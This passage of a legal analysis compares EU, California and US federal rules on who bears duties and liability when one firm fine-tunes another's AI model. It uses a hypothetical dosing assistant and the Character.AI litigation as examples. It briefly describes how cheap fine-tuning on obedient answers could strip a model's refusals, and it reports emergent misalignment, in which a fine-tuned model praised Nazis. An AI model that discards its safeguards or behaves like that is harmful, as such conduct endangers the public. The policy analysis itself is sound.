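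Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's indicative test for a significant change is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. The guidelines provide two fallback values for modifiers who cannot be expected to know how much computing the original took and cannot estimate it.

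| What the modifier knows about the original model | Computing above which the modifier becomes a provider |
|---|---|
| Its training computing, C | C/3 |
| Only that it has systemic risk | A third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24 operations |
| Only that it is another general-purpose model | A third of 10^23, or about 3.3×10^22 operations |

The European Commission chose a share rather than a fixed amount so that the rule would apply equally to large and small models. Engineers commonly estimate training computing as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training text. If a modifier trains the same N weights on a smaller amount of text, d, the share is 6Nd/6ND, or d/D, which doesn't depend on the model's size. In effect, the threshold is a third as much text as the original developer used, regardless of what the model learned from it.

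Few modifications are that large at present, and the European Commission describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. But a big company could exceed the one-third threshold. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that the later stages of training may have taken 40 per cent of all the computing behind o1, an OpenAI model. A company that used that much computing to modify somebody else's model would be well over the threshold.

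A modifier that exceeds the threshold must document the modification, adopt a copyright policy for the new training data and publish a summary of that data. It does not have to document the original developer's work. The duties are much heavier if the original model had systemic risk, because the European Commission presumes the modified one has it too. The modifier must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

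### A third of Aster's computing

Aster trained its base model with 5×10^25 operations, so the threshold is about 1.7×10^25. Brook used 10^22, which is 0.02 per cent of Aster's total and about 1/1,700 of the threshold. If Brook did not know Aster's figure and could not estimate it, the fallback value would apply, and Brook's total would still be less than 1/300 of it.

The fallback threshold is only a fifth of the true threshold for Aster's model, so a modifier who cannot find out how much computing Aster used becomes a provider at a lower level of computing than one who can. Aster could therefore make its larger modifiers more likely to take on duties by keeping the number secret.

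Removing a model's safeguards can take far less computing than Brook used. Suppose Aster's model has 400 billion weights, and somebody fine-tunes it on 10,000 examples of obedient answers to dangerous requests. If each example has 500 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), the training takes about 6 × (4×10^11) × (5×10^6), or 1.2×10^19 operations. That is less than a millionth of the line. The result might be a model that helps people acquire chemical weapons, which is the sort of systemic risk the Act is meant to address.

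This modifier could arguably be a provider anyway. The basic test is whether the change is significant, and the one-third figure is only an indication of that. Removing a very capable model's safeguards surely changes its systemic risk. But the European Commission tells companies in its FAQ that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original computing. A small firm could reasonably rely on that guidance.

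Companies can also stay below the threshold by splitting the work between them. An earlier draft would also have made a modifier a provider if its work took the combined total past 10^25 operations for the first time. Hacker and Holweg approved of this rule because it stopped companies from avoiding the systemic-risk duties by splitting a model's development. The final rules for modifiers omit this test. If one company trains a model with 9×10^24 operations and another adds 2×10^24, the total is above 10^25, but the second company has added only 22 per cent of the original amount.

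It is also unclear whether a modifier's successive rounds of training add up. The law firm Orrick advises modifiers to keep a running total in case they do (*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs*, 2025). Brook would need well over a thousand more rounds like its first before this mattered.

### Who has duties below the line

Aster remains the provider of its base model. It must keep technical documents for regulators, give firms like Brook the information they need to build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Because the model has systemic risk, Aster must also keep assessing and reducing that risk for as long as the model is in use. Developers of freely licensed open models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk.

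It is unclear who, if anyone, has to document Brook's changes. Orrick finds that neither the Act nor the guidelines address this, and reads them as implicitly leaving the duty with the original provider. Modifiers do not have to tell the original provider anything, so the firm recommends contracts that require reports and allow audits. That might work if Brook is a paying customer, but in the download variant Aster does not know that Brook exists.

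Hacker and Holweg think it makes no sense to give an original developer duties for a modification it often will not know about. They are right about documentation, because Aster cannot describe training examples it has never seen, but risk assessment is different. The European Commission moves duties to those who make large modifications partly because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how these will affect systemic risk, which implies that it can foresee the effects of smaller ones. Developers know that a little fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, so Aster should allow for this in its risk assessment before it publishes the weights.

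Brook has duties too, because the Act regulates finished AI systems separately from the models inside them. Brook is the provider of one such system, the dosing assistant, and the strictest rules apply if the EU classes it as high-risk, which is likely for a tool that recommends medicine doses. The one-third rule determines only who has the duties of a model's maker.

The name a firm gives a modified model can matter more than how much computing the firm used to modify it. Hacker and Holweg argue that a firm should count as the provider of a general-purpose model if it brands the model in a way that suggests it helped develop it. They think a firm called Prompt Company would do this by using the name "PromptCompany-GPT", but not by using an invented name such as "UnicornGPT". Orrick also treats release under the modifier's own name or trademark as a likely exception to the computing test.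 On this view, Brook could become a provider by calling its model BrookGPT, however little training it had done.

The guidelines' one-third rule applies only to modifiers who are separate from the original provider and do not act on its behalf, so control matters before the number of operations does. If Aster hires a contractor to fine-tune its model, the result counts as a later stage of Aster's own model. The European Commission adds in a footnote that when fine-tuning is hosted, who controls the weights may be an important factor. Aster controls them in the hosting variant, so the Commission might treat the fine-tuning as Aster's, and Aster would then have to cover it in its documents and risk assessments.

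This would go further than the effective control test, under which hosting alone did not make Aster responsible for Brook's decisions. Requiring Aster to produce documents and risk assessments is easier to defend than requiring it to pay compensation, because Aster has the training file and can do the work.

### Excluding the European market

An original developer can also avoid being the provider in Europe. Suppose Aster supplies its model only in the United States, where Brook builds it into the assistant. If Brook sells the assistant to clinics in Spain, the European Commission would treat the model as having entered the European market with it, and Aster would normally be the model's provider. But if Aster had "in a clear and unequivocal way" excluded distribution and use in the EU, including as part of other companies' products, Brook would be the provider instead.

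Brook would then have the duties for the whole model, not just for its own 0.02 per cent. It would have to document training it did not do and assess the systemic risk of a model it does not fully understand. Few small firms could manage this, so Brook would be wise to choose another model or stay out of Europe.

A written exclusion therefore has much more effect under the EU AI Act than a disavowal has under the law of state responsibility. Meta's complaint that the Chinese military's use of Llama was unauthorised hardly changed Meta's legal position, whereas a sentence in Aster's licence could move a set of duties to Brook. The European Commission's example concerns a model first supplied outside the EU, so Aster would have a weaker case if it put the weights on a public website where Europeans could download them.

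### Enforcement since August 2026

According to the guidelines, the European Commission could begin to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, order a provider to reduce risks or recall a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A recall would work well against a hosted model. If the weights had been published, it could stop further official downloads but would not remove copies already downloaded.

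In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to simplify how companies and regulators apply the Act. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (June 2026) discusses the proposal but still treats the point at which a fine-tuner becomes a provider as one of the Act's most significant grey areas. Teichmann suggests looking at how much the model's behaviour has changed or whether the modifier has put it to a high-risk use, neither of which the one-third rule measures. Because the rule is in guidelines and not in the Act, the Commission could replace it without new legislation, and it has said that its approach may change.

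### Hacker and Holweg's check for new risks

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third rule but also require "consequence scanning", a structured look at what could go wrong. It is taken from a method engineers use to rank failures by severity, likelihood and ease of detection. If the scan showed that a modification creates or worsens a major risk, the modifier would become a provider no matter how little computing it used. The heavier duties for systemic risk would apply only if the new risk were systemic.

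One option was to treat every fine-tuned model as substantially modified until full testing showed otherwise. That would fit the Act's purpose, but many small firms could not afford the testing. A computing threshold alone is cheap to apply but misses small modifications with large effects, such as the fine-tuning on insecure code that made GPT-4o praise Nazis.

Under Hacker and Holweg's test, a company that fine-tunes a model on ordinary industrial data would usually not become a provider, but someone who alters the weights to stop the model refusing dangerous requests usually would. They think that someone who overlooked the warning signs of suicide when training a chatbot on human feedback would typically be a new provider too. Brook's case is similar, since its training removed the referral to a pharmacist from a tool that recommends doses. Hacker and Holweg would excuse a modification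 that worsens one risk if it reduces others that matter more for the product's purpose, but for a dosing tool hardly any risk matters more than a wrong dose.

This is a better test of danger than the amount of computing alone. But the modifier does the scan and has a good reason to find nothing, because finding a major risk brings new duties. The scan also depends on somebody thinking of the risk, and hardly anyone would have thought of emergent misalignment before researchers found it.

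The test would help most with firms like Brook, which want to obey the law and would have to consider kidney patients before launch. People who strip safeguards on purpose will ignore a duty to scan, but the duty might make it easier for a regulator to punish them. Hacker and Holweg would apply the same finding in EU product liability law, so a new provider would also count as a new manufacturer.

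### What SB 1047 required

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, used fixed amounts of computing. Unlike the European guidelines, it set out what an original developer would have to do about derivatives. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*.

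The bill applied to "covered models", whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Someone who used at least 3×10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune a covered model would have made a new covered model and become its developer. A state agency could have changed both thresholds for operations starting in 2027.

Aster's model, at 5×10^25 operations, would have been too small for the bill to cover. If its successor took 2×10^26 operations and cost $150 million, a modifier would reach California's threshold with 15 per cent of the original computing, compared with a third under the European rule. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, California's threshold would be 3 per cent, because a fixed amount is a smaller share of a larger model's computing.

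Below the computing threshold, the bill called copies of a covered model "covered model derivatives". These included unmodified copies, copies changed in some way other than fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. They also included copies fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations, but the final text added that this fine-tuning had to cost more than $10 million. Taken literally, this meant that a copy fine-tuned for $10 million or less was not a derivative unless it fell into one of the other groups.

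That was probably a drafting mistake. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the definition of a fine-tuned covered model had no cost test in June 2024. The drafters may have copied the new condition into a clause where it did not belong. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, took the simpler view that a fine-tuned model had to reach the threshold to stop being a derivative. A court would have had good reason to agree, because the bill required developers to test for the effects of later modifications, expressly including the removal of safeguards. That requirement would have made little sense if cheaply fine-tuned models did not count as derivatives.

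The original developer's main duty was to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the derivatives caused or materially enabled a "critical harm". Before training, it had to write a safety plan explaining how it would test for the risks of later modifications. Before release, it had to add appropriate safeguards and take reasonable care that people could trace harmful acts to the model or derivative responsible. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause critical harm.

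California's bill would have required a developer to be able to shut down its model and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Both duties would have covered derivatives only if the developer controlled them.

If a violation caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the state's attorney general could have sought up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for a later violation. The attorney general could also have sued for damages. A developer could not have used a contract to pass this liability to its users. For this purpose, the bill would have voided clauses like the one in Meta's licence that makes users cover Meta's losses. It would also have voided a clause that Orrick recommends in Europe, which makes a modifier cover any fine the original provider receives because of the modifier's breach.

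The California bill would not have helped the kidney patient, because it covered only critical harms, such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Under the bill, modifiers would have remained responsible for their own acts, and the developer would have been responsible for careless preparation before release. The same division of responsibility could be used for smaller harms, and it is close to the duty of care that the history of Stable Diffusion supports.

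### Would the bill have discouraged open models?

Howell (2024), in *Regulating AI, Hypothetically and in Reality*, argued that California's bill would lead AI developers to release little and keep tight control of the rest, which would benefit companies that already keep their models closed. Howell compared the bill to a law that made artists liable for harm done by any work based on their own, and to one that made carmakers liable when somebody used a car to carry a suicide bomber. Howell expected artists and carmakers to respond to such laws in the same way.

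The sponsors' reply is largely in the limits they wrote into the bill. It required developers to take reasonable care, not to guarantee that every derivative was harmless. It excluded harms that came from information an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, and harms to which the model had not materially contributed. Howell objected that developers would have to monitor applications and shut them down, which they can't do with published weights. The shutdown duty in the final text covered only what the developer controlled.

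The comparison with cars is also weaker than it looks. Manufacturers are not responsible for every misuse, but failing to design a product against a foreseeable misuse can be a defect, as an Ohio court held in a case that Hacker and Holweg cite. A carmaker can do almost nothing about suicide bombers, but an AI developer can test what happens when somebody fine-tunes away its model's refusals, and can leave some dangerous material out of the training data.

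Howell's argument is stronger against the ban on release. If a model could give real help with a chemical weapon, and anybody could remove its refusals for a few hundred dollars, it would have been very hard for the developer to publish the weights lawfully. That would have been a real loss to researchers and small firms, but the ban would have applied only where there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

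According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, Governor Newsom had a different objection. He thought the bill was based on a model's size instead of the risk of its use, so it would miss small models in dangerous settings and burden large ones in harmless settings. Missing small models is a fair criticism of any computing threshold. The criticism about large models is less convincing for derivatives, because once a model was large enough for the bill to apply, the developer's duties regarding its derivatives depended on the risk of critical harm.

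### SB 53 and the proposals in Congress

Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) names Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 1047, as the law's author. SB 53 is mainly about transparency. It has no separate category for derivatives, and it does not repeat SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care that other people's versions of a model don't cause critical harm.

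SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the total includes later fine-tuning that a developer applies to an earlier model. The wording leaves some doubt about whether a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model must count the original training as well as its own. If it must, even a firm like Brook would pass 10^26 as soon as it fine-tuned a large enough model. That would be the reverse of the European rule, and the legislature probably did not want it.

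Congress may override California's law, because a draft Senate bill would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that in September 2026 negotiators were discussing a duty of care that would require AI developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models, with a role for the federal courts. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

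Like the central part of SB 1047, this duty concerns the developer's own precautions. Its effect on derivatives would depend on whether reasonable steps include preparing for how others will modify the model. If they do not, a developer could meet the duty with safeguards that anyone can easily remove.

Other senators wanted to hold companies liable after harm occurred. At a hearing on 30 September, Josh Hawley called for a law making companies liable for attacks by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described the bill as upcoming. By the evening of 1 October, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that Hawley and Chris Murphy had introduced it. According to that report, both operators and developers of agents would face criminal and civil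 liability for hacking.

A bill like this needs a clear definition of "developer". If a criminal fine-tunes Aster's published model into a hacking agent, the developer could be Aster, the criminal or both. If Aster counts as the developer and the law doesn't require fault, the law would come close to the position Howell feared, in which anyone who makes a model is responsible for whatever other people turn it into.

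In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed a House bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

### Computing and control compared

A computing threshold determines when a modifier has done enough to count as a maker, while a control test determines when the original developer is responsible for what the modifier did.

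| Test | What it measures | Who is responsible for a derivative that does not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| EU one-third rule | Computing added, as a share of the original | Aster has duties for the base model and Brook for its product. Responsibility for documenting the change is unclear. |
| Hacker and Holweg's test | The same share, or a new or greater major risk | As under the EU rule, but fewer dangerous derivatives fall below the line |
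| SB 1047 | Computing and cost, in fixed amounts | The original developer must take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. |
| Effective control | Whether Aster directed the operation that went wrong | Brook. Aster is responsible only for breaches of its own duties. |
| Overall control | Whether Aster supported Brook and helped to plan and supervise its work | Brook, with the same exception for Aster |

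The two kinds of test can easily give different answers. Aster's managers might decide which tests Brook runs and when the assistant goes on sale. Brook's training would still take 0.02 per cent of the original computing, a figure that does not reflect Aster's part in those decisions. Conversely, a rival laboratory might download Aster's model and train it with another 2×10^25 operations. The laboratory would then be a provider under the European rule, even if the resulting model injured someone because of a flaw in Aster's original that the new training had not changed.

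A threshold is useful because companies can apply it before anyone gets hurt. Brook can work out its share in a few minutes, whereas a court may spend months reviewing messages and hearing witnesses to find out who directed the testing. Computing is therefore a reasonable way to decide who must register a model, document it and report incidents, but a poor way to decide who pays for an injury, because the amount of training is weak evidence of what caused the harm.

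Original developers should arguably also have some safety duties whatever the modifier's share of computing. Discussing which models the Act should cover, Hacker and Holweg point out that building in safeguards at the source is generally cheaper for one company than adding them later is for a thousand. This argument applies to general safeguards, such as keeping refusals in place after ordinary fine-tuning, but not to testing a dosing tool on patients with weak kidneys, which only Brook had reason to do.

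The shares of computing would be a crude way for a court to divide blame, though a lawyer for Brook might argue that Aster should bear most of it because Aster did 99.98 per cent of the training behind the assistant. That training mostly taught the model language and general knowledge, and Aster's own version included advice to check with a pharmacist. Brook removed that advice through fine-tuning that made up the other 0.02 per cent.

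## Google and Character.AI, and the EU product liability law: the supplier of a component

Product liability law can make a developer pay for an injury regardless of its share of the computing, and even if it had little control over whoever modified its model. If a defective part makes a finished product dangerous, its supplier may be liable alongside the company that built the product. Megan Garcia used this argument against Google after her son's death, and a new European directive applies a version of this rule to software.

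### What linked Google to the start-up

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or professionals such as therapists. He became withdrawn, and in February 2024 he died by suicide shortly after exchanging messages with one of the chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and Character Technologies, the start-up that made the app, along with the start-up's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas.

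The main ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. The judge ruled before any trial, so she had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true.

| Link | What Garcia alleged | When |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | The founders developed LaMDA, a chatbot model, at Google and began work on the start-up before they left. | Until November 2021 |
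| Technology | Google contributed AI technology and intellectual property to the app. | Before the app's launch in 2022 |
| Cloud services | Google supplied the specialised chips that ran the start-up's model, and received a note convertible into shares. | From May 2023 |
| Licence deal | In a $2.7 billion deal, Google licensed the start-up's model and rehired the founders and several key employees. | August 2024 |

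Google said it had only a licence agreement with the start-up and owned no stake in it, according to TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role*. Google also denied creating, designing or managing the app "or any component part of it", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

The licence deal cannot have contributed to the death, because it came five months later. Google was also paying to use the start-up's model under the deal, not licensing a base model to the start-up. At most, the deal was indirect evidence of how close the companies had been earlier.

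Character Technologies had its own language model, so the app was not simply a fine-tuned copy of a Google model. Garcia alleged that its underlying model "was invented and initially built at Google", but only "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they cannot yet support with direct evidence. The characters that users create on the app are not derivatives either, because a user only types in a name and a description. The case matters for derivatives because the court had to decide which links make one company a supplier of another's AI product.

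Garcia also claimed that the founders had set up the company to get around Google's safety rules. Google had refused to release LaMDA in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. On Garcia's account, the founders then left, released a similar product under another name, and later returned to Google, leaving "a shell of a company". If Google had planned this, its position would have resembled that of Belgrade, which reorganised its forces in Bosnia only on paper. But Garcia made the claim to argue that the Florida court had jurisdiction over the founders, and the judge only gave her time to look for evidence.

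### Google as the maker of a component

Under Florida law, a company that makes a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

The court rejected part of Garcia's theory. It reasoned that Google would not have supplied a component if the start-up had merely used technology similar to LaMDA's that Google had already made public. The judge relied on a case in which makers of generic drugs had copied the wording of a brand's label, but the brand's owners had not supplied them with anything.

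A developer that publishes weights is in a different position, though it might claim the same protection. Someone who downloads the weights puts the developer's actual work into the product, like a firm that installs an engine the inventor gave it for free, rather than one that reads about the engine and builds its own.

Beyond the use of published ideas, Garcia had alleged that the app ran on Google's architecture and "wouldn't be a product" without Google's chips. The judge held that such involvement, if true, could amount to substantial participation in integrating Google's models into the app.

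This part of the ruling is open to doubt. The judge contrasted Google with a firm that had designed car seats with a carmaker and still had not substantially participated in integrating them. Renting out computers seems to involve less design work than that. At a trial, Garcia would have needed evidence that Google's staff had helped decide how the model worked in the app.

Garcia alleged that the model was defective because it seemed too human. The characters stuttered, said "uhm" and often insisted they were real people, which she argued led her son to treat the messages as if a person had written them. The defendants replied that the app was a service, not a product. The court treated it as a product only for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, not for claims about ideas expressed in it.

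That distinction could weaken a claim by Brook's patient. A wrong dose is information, so the companies might argue that the complaint is about content. The patient would answer that the content was wrong because of a design choice, the training that removed the referral to a pharmacist.

### Google as a helper

Garcia's other main claim was that Google had aided and abetted the start-up. She had to allege that the start-up had committed a wrong, that Google actually knew of it, and that Google gave substantial assistance. Alleging only that Google should have known would not have been enough.

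The judge found it plausible that Google knew, because Google's researchers had reported dangers in LaMDA. The judge distinguished Google's assistance from Twitter's in the Istanbul nightclub case because Google's cloud services were available only to sophisticated customers and Google had allegedly tailored them to Character.AI.

The finding on Google's knowledge might not have held up later in the case. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the judge could not yet consider what either company had done to fix the problems after 2021. If Google believed the problems had been fixed, it did not know that Character.AI was distributing a defective product. Evidence that a developer knew of a flaw in its own model is therefore weaker than evidence that it knew someone else's product still had the flaw.

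The court also allowed the negligence claim to go ahead. It held that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and had been in a position to control it. It did not explain what Google in particular could have controlled.

### The settlement and the bankruptcy

Garcia's case settled before she had proved her allegations against Google. A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that she had reached an agreement with all the defendants, ABC 17 News reported. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and the terms were not immediately available. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The court's earlier ruling therefore shows what a claimant can allege to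 get past an early challenge, but not that Google was liable.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026)). Lawsuits were probably not the largest cause. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing 404 Media, reports that the company was losing $8–9 million a month in August and spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of the year.

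People with claims against Character.AI may recover little. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported debts of more than $50 million. In early December, Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the app, and Disney won a licence to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) put the cash part of the winning bid for the app at $24.7 million and noted that the company still faced private lawsuits. The two cash payments total $44.7 million, less than the reported debts.

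The new owner may not be liable either. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the contract the new owner signed in November, at a lower price, required a court order finding that it had no liability for "any user interactions" before the sale closed. The bankruptcy court scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December to decide whether to approve the sales (Faisal, 2026, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*).

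A victim in this position has good reason to sue a supplier that can still pay. But Google's wealth is not a reason to hold it responsible, and a claimant would still have to prove that Google supplied a defective component or knowingly helped.

The supplier may also change over time. Character Technologies told the bankruptcy court that it had cut costs by further training open-weight models instead of developing its own, which made it a modifier of other developers' models. Someone injured by a later version of the app might have to seek compensation from whichever company published those weights, which may never have dealt with the start-up.

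### The European directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The directive covers software, including software that a company runs on its own servers. It names AI systems as an example of software but does not mention models. Once weights are running inside a product, they determine what it does, so it would be a weak defense if a developer argued that they are mere information, like the source code that the directive excludes.

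A person can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and some damage to property and data. An invasion of privacy is not enough by itself, so the victim of a sexual deepfake would need medical evidence of harm.

The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May 2026. The previous directive, from 1985, still covers older products. If Aster released its model in 2025 and Brook launched the assistant in 2027, a court might have to apply the older law to the model and the newer law to the assistant.

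A directive takes effect mainly through national legislation, which member states had to bring into force by 9 December 2026 (EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*). A patient would sue under that legislation. In a country that missed the deadline, the patient generally could not rely on the directive itself against a private company. With a few exceptions, national laws may not be stricter or more lenient than the directive.

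### Whose control counts?

The maker of a defective component is liable if the component made the finished product defective and became part of it within the "manufacturer's control". In that phrase, the manufacturer is the maker of the finished product. Brook chose to build its assistant on Aster's model, so the control condition is met. The patient must still prove that Aster's model was defective and that its defect made the assistant defective.

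This is why component liability does not require attribution. Aster would be liable because it supplied a defective model, just as a firm that supplies cracked brake pads is liable even though it did not control the carmaker. Unlike liability for failing to prevent harm in the earlier cases, Aster's liability would not depend on what it knew about Brook or whether it had tried to stop the launch.

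Whether Aster has to answer for changes to its model after release depends partly on its control. A manufacturer controls a change if it makes the change itself, or if it authorises or consents to someone else making it. It also keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply updates. This test is much looser than effective control, because giving permission can be enough, as can being able to supply updates without ever doing so.

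According to the explanatory paragraphs of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a manufacturer does not consent to the integration of another company's component merely by making integration technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid it.

It is harder to say whether an open licence counts as authorisation. Many open licences expressly allow people to modify the weights. On a literal reading, this permission is authorisation, so every derivative would be within the original developer's control. A narrower reading makes more sense, because the directive's example of consent is an appliance maker that agrees to let another company supply updates for its appliance, while a licence that lets anyone modify the weights is closer to not forbidding modification. But the directive's limit on consent mentions only integration and connection,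 not modification, so a court could still take the literal view.

A ban on medical use could therefore help Aster more under EU product liability law than Meta's military ban helped Meta under the law of state responsibility, because Aster could hardly have authorised a change that its licence prohibited.

### Defences for the supplier and the modifier

A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it released the product. It loses this defence if the defect came from something within its control, whether software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification. A developer that can still correct a model therefore has a reason to do so after release, although it is not liable if the owner of a copy fails to install the correction.

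Aster would also have a defence, as the maker of a component, if it proved that the defect was due to the design of Brook's assistant or to instructions that Brook had given Aster. This defence looks strong in the download variant, because Brook's training removed the safe answer.

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it commercially, counts as its manufacturer. They can escape liability by proving that the defect relates to a part the modification did not affect. This rule works well for a repair shop that replaces the screen of a phone whose battery later catches fire, but poorly for AI models, because fine-tuning can affect any answer a model gives, as emergent misalignment shows. A modifier's best evidence would therefore be that an unmodified copy gives the same harmful answer.

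Both companies could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. This defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not on what the company itself knew. Before researchers published their findings on emergent misalignment in 2025, it might have protected Aster and Brook from a claim by the receptionist whom the assistant encouraged to take sedatives, but it would be hard to use now. Member states can remove the defence in some circumstances, so the outcome could differ between countries.

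Under the directive, a third party's misconduct does not reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defective product. The directive gives the example of a criminal who exploits a security weakness. A claimant could argue by analogy that a model is defective if anyone can cheaply remove its safeguards. Aster would reply that the modified model is a new product made by somebody else. The result would depend on whether the public is entitled to expect safeguards that survive fine-tuning, which no court has decided under the directive.

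If both companies are liable, the patient can recover the full amount from either one. The company that pays may then claim against the other under national law. The companies can't use a contract to limit what they owe the patient.

### Free software outside business

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product it sells, the company is liable for defects in the software, but the volunteers who wrote it are not.

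Few large developers could rely on this exception. Free supply can still be commercial, and a company that publishes weights to attract customers for its paid services would probably be acting commercially. Its licence may not qualify either. The directive describes free software as software that anyone may run, change and redistribute, while Meta's Llama licences forbid some uses and require the largest companies to ask for permission. CompVis, the university group that published the first versions of Stable Diffusion, would have had a better argument that its activity was not commercial, although its licence also banned some uses.

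### Should a new provider also be a new manufacturer?

Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act and the directive should use the same definition of a substantial modification, so that anyone who modifies a model enough to become a new provider under the Act would also become a new manufacturer under the directive. They would simplify the Act's paperwork for small firms but leave those firms' liability unchanged.

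The directive gives their argument some support, because a modification that is substantial under product safety law is also substantial under the directive. If the AI Act counts as product safety law for this purpose, its test could apply under the directive too. A company would then need to assess its modification only once.

Matching the two laws would work badly with the European Commission's one-third rule. A firm could strip the safeguards from Aster's model and sell the result while using far too little computing to become a provider. Under a strict match, the firm would not become a manufacturer by modifying the model, even though it had created the danger. Hacker and Holweg avoid this result because their own test also includes new or greater risks, so their case for matching the two laws depends on adopting that test.

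Under the directive's fallback test, which applies where safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial only if it increases or changes the danger and also changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. If Aster's assessment covered medical fine-tuning in detail, Brook's modification might not be substantial under this test. Brook's status under the AI Act does not depend on what Aster wrote, so the two laws could lead to different results for the same modification.

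This would make little practical difference for Brook, which is a manufacturer in any case because it develops the assistant and sells it under its own name. The match matters more for firms that release only a modified model.

A company that becomes a model's new provider under the AI Act can reasonably be presumed to be a new manufacturer under product liability law, since a company that has changed a model that much can usually be expected to answer for the result. But falling short of the AI Act's threshold doesn't show that a company isn't a manufacturer, because it may still have made the change that hurt someone. The modifier's new status also shouldn't release the original developer, who can remain liable for a defect that was already in the base model.

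### Aster, Brook and the defective part

| Variant | Is Aster liable under Florida's component rule? | Is Aster liable under the EU directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Download | Only if the base model was itself defective | Only if the base model was defective and Aster published it commercially |
| Assistance | Quite possibly, because its engineers helped to build the assistant | Quite possibly, unless the fault lay in Brook's design or instructions |
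| Hosting | Arguable | Probably, with the same defence |
| Advertising | As for a download | As for a download, unless Aster presents itself as the assistant's maker |

In the download variant, the safe answer from Aster's unmodified model is good evidence that the model was not defective. The patient could still argue that a model sold as suitable for medical products is defective if ordinary medical fine-tuning makes it stop referring people to a pharmacist. A clear warning from Aster might have left Brook alone at fault under a duty of care, but under the directive a warning can't by itself make an otherwise defective product safe.

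The assistance variant fits the Florida rule better than Google's cloud services did. Aster's engineers worked on the assistant itself and helped choose the examples that removed the referral. A court could find that Aster substantially participated in the integration that made the product defective, even if the base model was sound. Under the directive, Aster could not easily argue that the defect arose later and outside its control, because it agreed to the modification. It could still blame Brook's design, but less convincingly if its own engineers had helped with it.

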